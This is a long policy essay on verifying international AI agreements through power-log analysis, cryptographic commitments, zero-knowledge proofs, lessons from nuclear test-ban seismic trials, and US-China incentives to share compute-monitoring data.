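Suppose a state reports that a site has 30,000 chips and shares its hourly power readings. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site would draw 42 megawatts at full load. Throughout February the load rises and falls each day around an average of 20 megawatts. At 14:00 on 3 March it jumps to 40 megawatts and stays there for 60 days, except for interruptions of 5, 9 and 31 hours, when it drops to 12 megawatts. On 2 May the daily cycle returns.

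A rival would guess that the operator had stopped serving customers from this site in order to train a model. The chip count then gives an upper bound on the size of the run. The load was high for 1,395 hours, or 5.02 million seconds, and each chip might be rated at 10^15 operations per second:

30,000 × 10^15 × 5.02 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

At a more realistic 40 per cent of the rated speed, the total is 6 × 10^25. Even the upper bound depends on the chips' number format. Kimpson and colleagues note that the rated speed of an Nvidia A100 doubles, from 312 to 624 trillion operations per second, when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

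The rival learns much more about timing. It knows to the hour when the apparent run began and ended, and so roughly when to expect a new model. It knows that interruptions took up 3 per cent of the 60 days, which hints at how reliable the hardware is. If the 31-hour gap coincided with a regional power cut, the rival also learns that the site's backup supply can't keep a training run going, which would interest anyone planning sabotage.

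Monthly averages hide less than one might expect. For February to May they would be 20, 38.1, 38.4 and 21.0 megawatts. If the rival assumes a single jump from 20 to 40 megawatts, it can estimate how much of March the site spent at the higher load:

(38.1 − 20) ÷ 20 ≈ 91 per cent of 31 days ≈ 28 days

This puts the start on 3 March, and the same calculation for May puts the end on 2 May. The upper bound on compute barely changes either. A site with a less regular load would give vaguer dates, but in this example averaging conceals only the daily cycle and the individual interruptions. The other member states have to wait until April for the first sign of a run, and they can't see the sudden rise and flat top that made training seem likely.

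How often the body reports matters as much as how much detail it gives. A yes-or-no report would reveal only whether the site had carried out a run above an agreed threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP. If states received it once a quarter, they would learn that a run had passed the threshold at some point in those three months. A daily report could also reveal when the run began. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 30,000 chips need 9.6 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the answer changed to yes on 13 March, a rival who knew the chip count could work back to a start on 3 March.

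States that received only a yes-or-no answer could not apply their own thresholds and would have to trust whoever worked it out.

### Sharing less, later or with fewer people

The simplest protection is to collect only metadata, such as chip numbers and hours of use, as Trager suggested for cloud companies. The power-log example used only metadata, so metadata alone can reveal a company's schedule, but not its methods. However, recipients would be unable to check safety tests or training data.

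Publishing only national totals hides each site's reading, provided the country has enough sites. The extra 20 megawatts in the example would be 0.4 per cent of a national total of 5,000 megawatts. In a country with a single large site, though, the total is almost the same as that site's reading. In other countries, a rival with satellites could estimate the readings of all the sites but one and subtract them from the total. National totals would help governments follow the growth of computing power around the world, but they would be nearly useless for finding a forbidden run.

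Sharing data after a delay protects developers' schedules, because the start date of a run is worth much less to competitors once the model is on sale. With a six-month delay, however, states would not see the jump of 3 March until September, four months after the run had finished. By then the developer could have copied the model many times. Delay is therefore suitable for statistics and chip registers, but not for alerts, which have to arrive early to be useful.

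A body could also send summaries to everyone and restrict the details to a smaller group. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that data centres could file hardware inventories privately with a central authority, much as the IAEA keeps states' nuclear declarations confidential. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve soon, because no authority has the power to demand the inventories. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would require inspectors to protect sensitive information and pass on to the Executive Council only what was relevant to the treaty. Under either arrangement, countries outside the smaller group would have to rely on others' accounts of what the records contained.

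### Fixing the record now and opening it later

Hash commitments, which Cankaya and colleagues propose for a cluster's network traffic, would also let an operator keep its log secret without being able to rewrite it. The procedure could work as follows:

1. Every hour, the operator adds a long random number to the latest log entry and calculates a hash of the two together.
2. It sends the hash to every member state and keeps the entry and the random number.
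3. If nobody challenges the operator, the log never leaves the building.
4. If a challenge succeeds, the operator hands over the disputed entries and their random numbers.
5. The checker recalculates the hashes and compares them with those that states already hold.

A reading between 0 and 42 megawatts, to the nearest tenth, has only 421 possible values, so without the random number a rival could hash them all and see which one matched. Because each hour has its own hash, the operator can reveal the 168 entries for one disputed week and keep the rest of the year's 8,760 secret.

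This method costs little and leaves no central store of data worth stealing, because the hashes are worthless by themselves. An operator could still delete its log, but it could not then answer a challenge.

This secrecy means that the other states learn nothing until somebody makes a challenge, so they need a satellite image, an informant or an alert from a meter to know when to make one. A false entry also produces a valid hash, so an independent meter has to sign the readings before the operator commits to them. If the operator refuses to open its log, governments must decide what the refusal means, as they did with Iraq.

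### Proving a claim without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. An operator that had committed to its meter readings could use one to show that a month's electricity stayed below an agreed limit. Any state could check the proof with public software without seeing the readings. The proof should require little computing, because it covers only several hundred additions. But a limit on electricity limits computation only loosely, as the experiments with A100 chips showed.

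Proofs about AI models take far more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove an operator carried out each training step on the data and model it had committed to, then combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods can take hundreds of seconds to prove how a model with billions of parameters answered a single query. A frontier training run involves vastly more computation than a query, so a complete proof of one looks impractical for now.

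Some methods require less computation but prove less. Anchuri and colleagues replace full proofs with checks on samples of the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also describes a proof that a finished model performs as well on an auditor's chosen examples as its developer claims. The computation this proof requires does not depend on the number of training steps. A monitoring body could use it to test a claim about a model's performance, but not to find out how much compute the developer had used.

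Even a perfect proof covers only the work an operator declares. Kimpson and colleagues point out that proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and cite research in which a "hollow" model passed a proof of inference with little computation. States would still need chip counts and meters to look for undeclared work.

### Could these methods break the deadlock?

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that privacy-preserving methods would let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without giving away their secrets. Human inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can examine a piece of software down to the last byte and confirm that it will release only the agreed result. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this approach by running jointly inspected code on private data from more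 than one organisation.

This directly addresses the obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe, which their model predicts would disappear if monitoring revealed only compliance. The software would serve the same purpose as the sensor at the missile factory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly concludes that secure, affordable and privacy-preserving hardware checks are among the preparations that could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear negotiators managed.

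Harack accepts that confidential computing, the protected mode on recent Nvidia chips, is probably secure enough for commercial models but perhaps not for government secrets.

For state secrets, Harack proposes combining commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The operator's hardware would commit to its computations as they happened. Later, the operator would bring the data to the neutral centre, where software would compare them with the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The tests could stay secret too, which matters because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and because an operator who had seen the questions could train its model to pass. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think such a scheme could be possible within a few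 years if governments made a serious effort.

States may not agree on whose computers to trust inside such a centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side bring its own. Both sets of machines would rerun a sample of the recorded work, and the two sides would compare the results in confidence. To prevent leaks, the paper also proposes physically isolating the machines from outside networks and wiping their memory.

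Daley agrees that a well-designed zero-knowledge protocol can limit what an exchange reveals. But the answer still reveals something, as the daily yes-or-no report showed, and a rival can combine it with satellite images, hiring records and chip shipments. A protocol also cannot determine how much remaining doubt a government should accept.

Harack has the stronger argument on narrow questions, such as whether a declared run exceeded a limit. A reliable answer would leave opponents of the agreement less doubt to exploit, which should slow Daley's loop. Privacy-preserving methods help much less in finding undeclared sites, because nobody can run a calculation on data from a building they haven't found. A government may then have to ask for physical access, which would revive the old conflict.

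The neutral centre would be a third-party monitor. Coe and Vaynman note that such a monitor could in principle remove the conflict altogether, but only if both sides believe that it is impartial and that the other side's spies can't penetrate it. The inspectors in Iraq did not meet the second condition. With 188 countries supplying staff, a global centre would be harder to protect than a bilateral one.

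*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises companies and governments to build AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors would have access to fewer unrelated secrets. This precaution is cheap and requires no cryptography. It is most useful before construction starts, and companies are building large sites now.

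### Rules at the chemical weapons body and the CTBTO

The OPCW has more experience with industrial secrets than the CTBTO, because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. Its members can classify the information they submit. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the Director-General can also treat information as confidential if its release could damage the state concerned or the working of the treaty. Staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work. Governments that receive it must protect it at the same level and, if asked, explain how they handle it.

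This secrecy is limited, because members routinely receive each other's initial and annual declarations, which they need to judge compliance. During an inspection, the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets the host point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the visit, but the host must still show that it is complying. Twenty years after the convention took effect, the member states revised their procedures for classifying information, releasing it and dealing with breaches (OPCW, 2017).

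The test-ban treaty also requires its organisation to request only the data it needs and to protect confidential information about civil and military activities. Every member can still receive the monitoring network's full recordings. These duties would matter more in an on-site inspection, when the host country could shield sensitive places from view.

An AI body would need rules closer to the OPCW's, but if states could classify whatever they liked, the United States and China might withhold everything useful. The agreement should therefore list the minimum data that every member must receive, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with declarations. This list could reasonably include quarterly threshold reports, hashes and alerts, which reveal little about how a company trains its models.

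### Would tiered access still be equal?

The system could restrict some kinds of data more than others and still give members equal legal rights of access, as long as the same rules applied to every state. Every member could receive the alerts and hashes, and any member could use the same procedure to request that the underlying log be opened. MIRI's 2025 design does not provide equal access, since it guarantees information about declared training runs only to the United States and China.

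Even if all states had equal access to a small amount of shared data, some would know far more than others. American analysts could combine a yes-or-no report with satellite images and intercepted messages, whereas Kenya might have only the report. Each reduction in the shared data therefore hurts the smaller country more. Requiring members to prove that they can protect sensitive files could widen the gap by shutting out the countries with the weakest cybersecurity.

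A secure reading room at the body's headquarters would let analysts from any country study an opened log without taking a copy. Members could pay the travel costs of analysts from poorer states. Rivals' analysts could also use the room and would remember some of what they read, so operators would probably insist that it hold only the records in dispute.

Zero-knowledge proofs would treat states most evenly, because Kenya could check a proof on a laptop as well as an American intelligence agency could. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that security features built into chips would make oversight more multilateral as well as more private. But Kenya could check only the statements that negotiators had chosen in advance, while American analysts could still use their own satellite images to investigate other questions.

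## Could the system be built before there is a treaty?

Governments could start building an AI monitoring system before they agree on any limits, as seismologists did for the test ban. Seismologists spent two decades designing and testing a shared network, mostly while no ban was in prospect. Several proposals would give AI monitoring a similar start and produce measurements that researchers badly need. But an early AI system would reveal less about countries that refuse to take part, because a meter records only the data centre it is installed in, while a seismometer can also detect explosions in other countries.

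### Three trials in twenty years

In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and discussed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts, each with about ten seismic sensors. Nobody built it, as Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story*, a history by one of the seismologists who designed its successor. In 1973, after another expert meeting, the Swedish researchers Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a standing group, and the Geneva disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) in July 1976.

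The group's task was to specify a network of stations, the links between them and the centres that would process the data. According to VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), governments had "little or no political appetite" for a test ban at the time. The group included American and Soviet scientists and took every decision by consensus. It ran three large trials, mostly using natural earthquakes.

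| Trial | Data exchanged | Countries | Stations | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | Measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength | 37 | 75 | Washington, Moscow, Stockholm |
| April to June 1991 | The same measurements, plus recordings of the signals | 34 | 60 | Canberra, Washington, Moscow, Stockholm |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | Continuous recordings from the main stations | 45 after a year, over 50 in all | 127 after a year | Arlington, Virginia |

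In a 1984 trial, countries sent their seismic measurements over the telex network that weather services used. Every participant could have all the data and would draw its own conclusions about whether someone had tested a bomb, so this part of the test-ban model is older than the treaty. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Huszar and colleagues, 1986) describes the problems at the Washington centre. Many messages broke the agreed format, and programmers had to keep rewriting the software that read them. Duplicate and late messages made it hard to track what had arrived, and computer crashes delayed the analysis. A week or two into the trial, background tremors increased and disrupted the automatic detector until staff changed its frequency range. A design on paper would probably not have revealed these problems, which had little to do with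 whether seismology could detect an explosion.

The 1991 trial covered 42 days and added recordings, which contain far more data than measurements. The group prepared with smaller tests, including one with 24 countries. Conference on Disarmament (1991), the group's official progress report, shows that the formats had improved, with errors in fewer than 2 per cent of 36,000 messages. But about 20 per cent of the 65,000 reported signals arrived after the deadline, and analysts failed to match more than half of all reported signals to any event.

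The four centres, which analysed the data separately, also disagreed. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four. The bulletins were usually a day or two late, and a few were at least fifteen days late. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network recorded many European quarry blasts and had little coverage of Africa or South America. After fifteen years of work, the group had still not studied how to use such data to tell explosions from earthquakes.

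Reconciling four sets of results proved so complicated that the group chose a single centre for its third trial. North and Stead add in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that rapid political changes had removed long-standing objections to sharing continuous recordings in real time. From January 1995, the prototype centre published a reviewed list of events for every day except during one week in May 1995, when its database failed. The lists covered 99,212 events over five years. Analysts rejected about half of the events that software proposed in the first analysis, and had to add about a tenth of the final list themselves.

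Recruiting countries took much longer than expected. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, reports that new participants often needed money or technical help from another country. The plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, but after a year the network had 42 and 85. The network detected about as many events as theory predicted where coverage was good, but coverage was still uneven. The group also needed better ways to confirm that data were authentic.

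### From prototype to provisional network

When treaty negotiations began in 1994, the system was already taking shape, so the diplomats could draw on it. On 20 February 2000, the International Data Centre in Vienna took over the daily work from the prototype centre in Arlington. The prototype centre continued to test improvements and delivered its software in stages until early 2002. Many of the group's experts went on to work for the new organisation or represent their countries there.

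The preparatory commission has operated the network ever since, so states will evidently pay for monitoring and send their data before an agreement takes effect. But the commission started with a signed treaty that listed the stations and defined what they should detect. No such treaty exists for AI, so the trials are a closer precedent than the provisional network.

The trials had government backing, however. According to VERTIC, Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, concluded that its link to the disarmament conference had allowed governments to invest in stations and tests. A long mandate also kept the work going without any commitment to negotiate. An AI group would need similar backing, which none of the current proposals has yet.

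Good technical work does not produce a treaty by itself. Daley points out that in the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, neither number came from a technical expert. Scientists could describe how much uncertainty each number would leave, but governments had to decide how much to tolerate.

### Public clusters and Australian data centres

Among the AI proposals, the Open Compute Verification Observatory most resembles the early seismic trials. Publicly funded computing centres would publish the readings their chips already report. They would label each recording as training, inference or work unrelated to AI, and researchers anywhere could use the archive to build detectors or try to fool them. The observatory would later add power meters, network taps and signed records from chips. In time it could become an international standards body, like the International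 Bureau of Weights and Measures.

The labels are the hardest part to get. Frontier developers have clusters of the right size but probably won't reveal what they ran on them, while individual researchers can label their work but have few chips. Public projects that train open models have both the scale and the labels. Switzerland's Alps cluster has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the Swiss AI initiative used it to develop Apertus. Because the model's weights and training data are already public, publishing the telemetry would reveal few secrets.

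This would fill a gap, because the main telemetry experiments used at most eight chips at a time, and the proposed power meter for a whole building has so far worked only in simulation. But Alps is a research cluster and doesn't serve chatbots to millions of people, so a detector developed there might raise false alarms at a busy commercial site. The seismologists' 1991 data was also unrepresentative, with a bias towards Europe and its quarries.

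An Australian proposal could supply some of the missing commercial data. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) calls on the Australian government to fund a research programme on AI verification, open to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. The government could also support voluntary pilots, in which operators would install monitoring instruments in working data centres and give researchers access. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development, and instruments are easier to include in a building's design than to add later.

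The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office and Australia's AI Safety Institute would define the programme. The office already works on nuclear and chemical verification, and the institute has links to frontier developers. But the institute has only 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years and no explicit mandate for verification.

The argument for Australia is that it has no frontier developer to protect and no advanced programme that could exploit a rival's secrets. It hosts 21 facilities of the test-ban network, the third most of any country. In 1996, when the test-ban talks were deadlocked, Australia took the treaty text directly to the UN General Assembly. The Lowy Institute commentary accepts that Beijing is unlikely to regard a US ally as neutral. This would matter a great deal if Australia judged China's compliance, but less if it published test results, because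 Chinese engineers could check them by repeating the tests.

### Experts first, or reports first

Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, propose an expert verification exchange because they think specialists in nuclear and AI verification need to talk to each other more. Both have worked on nuclear weapons policy, and they expect the main obstacles to be political, as they were with nuclear weapons. AI researchers may develop good methods and then struggle to turn them into agreements and lasting institutions, which is where nuclear specialists could help. They advise researchers to do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, because there may be little time to do it once one appears.

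An exchange could include experiments as well as discussion. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. American and Chinese engineers could measure a known training run in each other's data centres. One such experiment would be better evidence of whether the two rivals could work together than a large Swiss archive, but it would need permission from both governments. They might agree to it through the dialogue they announced alongside their AI incident channel.

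In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, suggests starting with self-reporting by companies, cryptographic audit trails or both, because secure monitoring chips are still years away. The most optimistic experts think that chips suitable for checks between states could be in mass production within two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

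The brief also describes an international system for sharing information about large training runs. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a run, and the compute provider would check the notification before supplying the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers this technically feasible. The system would be less voluntary than the other proposals, because someone would have to require providers to refuse customers who had not filed a notification. It would also do little about developers that own their data centres.

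### Volunteers may be the wrong countries

A voluntary archive might contain plenty of data from Switzerland and Australia but none from a government that wanted to train a model in secret. The plan for the observatory acknowledges this, but its first stage is meant to develop methods and a shared institution, not to detect secret training.

The seismic trials partly support this reply. In 1984, the Soviet Union contributed one station, at Obninsk near Moscow, and China contributed none. The trial was still worthwhile because participants learned how to exchange and process data, and Russia and China both later signed the treaty.

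However, each new seismic station made it harder for other countries to hide an explosion, whereas adding a cluster to an AI archive would reveal nothing about other clusters. Volunteers can show that a monitoring instrument works, but only laws or agreements can get it installed in the data centres that most need monitoring.

Some developers might volunteer too. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Anthropic has also taken part in a small demonstration of privacy-preserving checks. But giving outsiders a company's power readings is much harder than signing a letter, and no frontier developer has yet offered to do so for a shared archive.

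### A voluntary scheme may seem good enough

A company could join the observatory, advertise its openness and then argue that compulsory monitoring is unnecessary. The observatory's plan includes this objection, but its only reply is that the voluntary stage is a first step. Stating that intention would not stop a company or a government from presenting the voluntary stage as the final one.

The history of the test ban gives mixed evidence on whether building a monitoring system early makes a treaty less likely. The monitoring trials did not stop governments from negotiating a treaty with compulsory monitoring. But the provisional network has given states most of the treaty's data for more than 25 years, which makes it easier for them to leave the treaty unratified. Ratification has also stalled for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much difference this has made.

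One protection would be to publish the scheme's coverage and failures as prominently as its successes. On Epoch AI's figures, Alps has about 1 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, so nobody could reasonably claim that monitoring Alps amounts to monitoring frontier AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends a stronger safeguard, which is for governments to give an early, incomplete system the authority to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. A purely voluntary archive would have no such authority, so at least some governments would have to write that authority into law or an agreement.

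### Seismologists had more time

The Group of Scientific Experts held its first large trial after eight years of work, and the treaty came after twenty. AI developers may release several generations of models in two years.

Supporters of the observatory point to a much faster project. In July 2019, Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system failed for about a week, and the official channels gave out little information. Within roughly two months, volunteers had built Galmon, a network of receivers that tracks the satellites and publishes any anomalies. But Galileo broadcasts its signals to everyone, the EU publishes their format, and nobody was trying to deceive the volunteers. Galmon therefore shows how quickly people can analyse a public signal, but an AI observatory would first have to persuade operators to release private data.

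Much of the seismologists' delay came from the technology and politics of their time. In the 1970s, their telex links carried about 80 bits per second. Once they had faster links and governments stopped objecting to sharing continuous data, they went from the end of the second trial to full operation of the third in under four years. The prototype centre then added new functions every few months while publishing its daily lists. AI researchers already have fast networks, and AI chips already measure their own activity.

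However, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a research community in its infancy, short of talent, funding and coordination. AI monitoring also involves more kinds of evidence than seismology, some of them secret. VERTIC identified the same difficulty in 2017, when it consulted governments and researchers about a similar expert group for nuclear disarmament. The United Nations' *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) shows that officials were still discussing the idea six years later.

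Even with enough people, AI researchers would have to repeat their work more often than seismologists do. A seismic recording from 1984 is still useful, but a detector tested on this year's chips may fail when developers change their hardware or training methods. Trials should therefore be short and frequent, perhaps twice a year, and each should include the newest chips participants can obtain. This would keep the results current, but it wouldn't speed up negotiations between governments.

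### What a first trial would have to measure

If volunteers merely sent in labelled recordings, researchers would learn that honest operators can be honest. A useful trial would test whether analysts can find training that they don't know about. Ringdal recommends planning the evaluation before building the system, and giving it to experts who understand the system but do not run it. In an AI trial, these evaluators could arrange hidden training runs, disguise some of them as inference, and replace some genuine readings with forged or replayed ones. They would then measure:

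- the share of hidden runs that analysts find, and how long it takes them;
- the number of false alarms per site per day;
- the share of forged readings that analysts notice;
- the error in estimates of each run's total FLOP;
- the amount of data that arrives late, incomplete or in the wrong format;
- what a separate team, acting as a rival, can infer about the operator's secrets.

The trial would have to be large enough for the results to mean something. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a meter on a building's power supply raised a false alarm on about one day in a thousand. If a real detector raises no false alarms in N site-days, analysts can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ N. To support a rate of one in a thousand, they would need:

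3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 site-days, or 20 sites for 150 days

The 1991 seismic trial was almost this large, with 60 stations running for 42 days, or 2,520 station-days. The calculation assumes that the days are independent, so days from a site that repeats the same job every day would count for less.

Hidden runs need a similar calculation. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of them. Its chance of catching 59 in a row is:

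0.95^59 ≈ 4.8 per cent

If the system catches all 59 disguised runs, analysts can be about 95 per cent confident that it finds at least 95 per cent of such runs. If it misses one, they would need about 93 runs to support the same claim. Each type of disguise would need its own test, because some were much harder to detect than others in the chip experiments.

The choice of sites matters as much as their number. The trial should cover chips from both Nvidia and Huawei and include at least one busy commercial inference service, where false alarms seem most likely. Some operators should also try to cheat, perhaps for a prize, because evaluators who know how the detectors work may not think of every way to evade them.

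Finally, at least two teams should analyse the same data without consulting each other, preferably one American and one Chinese. When the prototype seismic centre tried this with two teams in 1996, their results differed mainly for events close to the limit of what the network could detect. Similar disagreements about small training runs would be tolerable, but if the teams disagreed about large ones, sending every government the same data would not settle many disputes.

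## Why would the leading AI states take part?

The test-ban network's facilities will stand in 89 countries, so each host supplies a small share of the recordings and receives those from all the others. A shared AI monitoring system, by contrast, would draw most of its data from a few companies in the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. If every chip produced the same number of records, the United States would supply 72 per cent of them and receive the other 28 per cent from other countries. A country with no data centres would receive all the records without supplying any.

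The US federal government would also learn about its own companies, since recent American reporting laws send incident reports to state offices. But Congress could get that information by passing a federal law, without sharing any of it with China. Only an international agreement could give the United States reliable reports from inside China's data centres.

### Mutual warning

Daley's reference case gives the United States and China a reason to join because neither would have to slow down. Each would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computation on covered chips. A run above that threshold would be illegal only if it went undeclared or unmonitored. Accepting these terms would be a much smaller concession than accepting MIRI's proposed ban.

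National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and cluster operators to keep records that reveal any tampering. A secretariat run by both countries would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare it with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested cheating. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley suggests tougher inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets.

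In return for less secrecy, each government would have less reason to fear a surprise. Without the system's warnings, it might respond to a rumour about its rival with an expensive emergency programme. Daley thinks the exchange is plausible if both sides expect to keep developing AI, if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if responding to a surprise would cost more than secrecy is worth.

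CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* observes that the US and Chinese governments both want the best commercial models and worry that those models could create unmanageable security threats.

### What if a lead could last?

The bargain fails if the leader expects to win outright. Declaring a decisive run would give the other side time to catch up, or to sabotage it. The country behind would still welcome the warning, but the leader would have little reason to give it. The leader's choice can be written as a simple comparison. It gains from joining if:

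chance of a surprise × cost of responding > loss in its chance of a monopoly × value of the monopoly

Suppose a state loses 100 units if it has to mount an emergency response and gains 10,000 from a lasting monopoly. The leader sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival will surprise it, so warning is worth 20 units. If declaring its own runs lowers its chance of a monopoly by 0.1 percentage points, it gives up 10 units by joining, less than the warning is worth, so it should join. If its chance falls by one percentage point, it gives up 100 units and should refuse. A rival that sees a 60 per cent chance of a surprise, and has almost no chance of a monopoly, would join either way.

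These numbers are invented, but with a prize this large, a loss of only 0.2 percentage points is enough to change the leading state's decision. Nobody can estimate the effect of a declaration that precisely, so the decision would depend heavily on what the state's leaders already believe about the race.

Many Americans hold views that make the bargain harder. A September 2025 Lawfare essay argues against racing for AI supremacy but accepts that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not squander it. *America First*, an August 2026 essay, goes further and claims that only one country can produce a frontier model. It asks whether the United States could therefore slow down by itself. If it could, it would need China's data less. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues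 that a unilateral slowdown would not work.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. This objection applies more strongly to limits on training, which could freeze the current ranking, than to a duty to declare training runs, so it is less of a problem for Daley's proposal. Daley accepts, however, that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

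### Two members, a coalition or every state

**A bilateral exchange** is the easiest to negotiate and would cover the countries where most frontier developers are based. Some of its supporters want to keep it very small. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the two sides swap technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, without negotiating an arms-control deal. Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue whose working groups would include company representatives and technical officials. Neither arrangement would provide continuous data on training runs, but either could build the contacts that Daley's version would need.

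Money would not be a serious obstacle. If two countries split the cost of a body as expensive as the CTBTO, each would pay about $70 million a year. By comparison, the 145,000 chips in the earlier example of a large run would cost about $4.4 billion at $30,000 each.

The greater weakness is that about 18 per cent of AI compute is outside the United States and China, nearly twice China's share. An American or Chinese company could train a model in a third country that had made no commitments. Daley accepts that a real agreement would need the help of other states that host chips, cloud services or parts of a distributed training run.

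**A coalition of willing states** could include those hosts, but it might not include China. Without China, its members would share data about American developers and learn little about Chinese ones, while China could keep training models in private and read whatever the coalition published. The members' main leverage would be trade, since they could make access to chips depend on joining. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten such restrictions to get a mutual deal. The threat might work, but it could also convince Beijing that the deal was meant to keep China behind.

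Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need enough confidence that the other was also constrained. A coalition without China could not give the United States that confidence, however much its members trusted one another.

**A universal system** would give every state the same data, as the test-ban network does, and spread the cost most widely. Under the UN's scale of contributions, the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent, which would be about $31 million and $28 million of a budget the size of the CTBTO's ($139 million). But the two countries would supply more than four-fifths of the records, and every other member would see them.

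| Membership | Who supplies data | Who receives it | Who pays | What non-members can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Companies in both countries | The two governments, through a joint secretariat | The two governments | Host undeclared runs; learn only what the pair publishes |
| Willing states | Companies and data centres in member states | Members | Members, probably with the richest paying most | Train in private, but risk losing access to members' chips |
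| All states | Mostly American and Chinese companies | Every member | Every member, according to its means | Host or carry out undeclared runs; a leading AI state that stayed out would leave a huge gap |

A bilateral agreement could expand to more countries if the two founders first agreed on a threshold, then invited host states to report runs above it. The full records would not have to be open to everyone at first. Each new host would close a gap in coverage without requiring the founders to disclose more.

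### Signs from Washington and Beijing

The strongest American support comes from people who build AI. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter asking the US to support pacing tools. Amodo argues that verification would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would coordinate their standards and pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first. The evaluators could provide much of the information that a power meter can't, because they would assess how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. But Beijing would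 be unlikely to accept findings from evaluators chosen by an American company, so an international system would need inspectors or instruments that both sides trusted.

In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still opposes a pause and wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls.

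Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that these proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The White House prefers voluntary action, and in September it reached an accord with AI companies. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

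Some opponents object to arms control itself. A July paper from NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, argues that China is behind in important areas and would gain by slowing everyone else down. It also rejects counting and capping AI like a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Daley's agreement largely avoids the first objection because it doesn't slow anyone who declares a run and accepts monitoring. The second objection is a reason to doubt any fixed compute limit, though an outdated threshold can still give useful warning of the largest runs.

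Trump has been willing to deal with China directly but not to accept worldwide rules. On 19 November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). Even his direct dealings with China have limits, as he rejected calls to work with it on AI safety a week after the September summit that produced the incident channel (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

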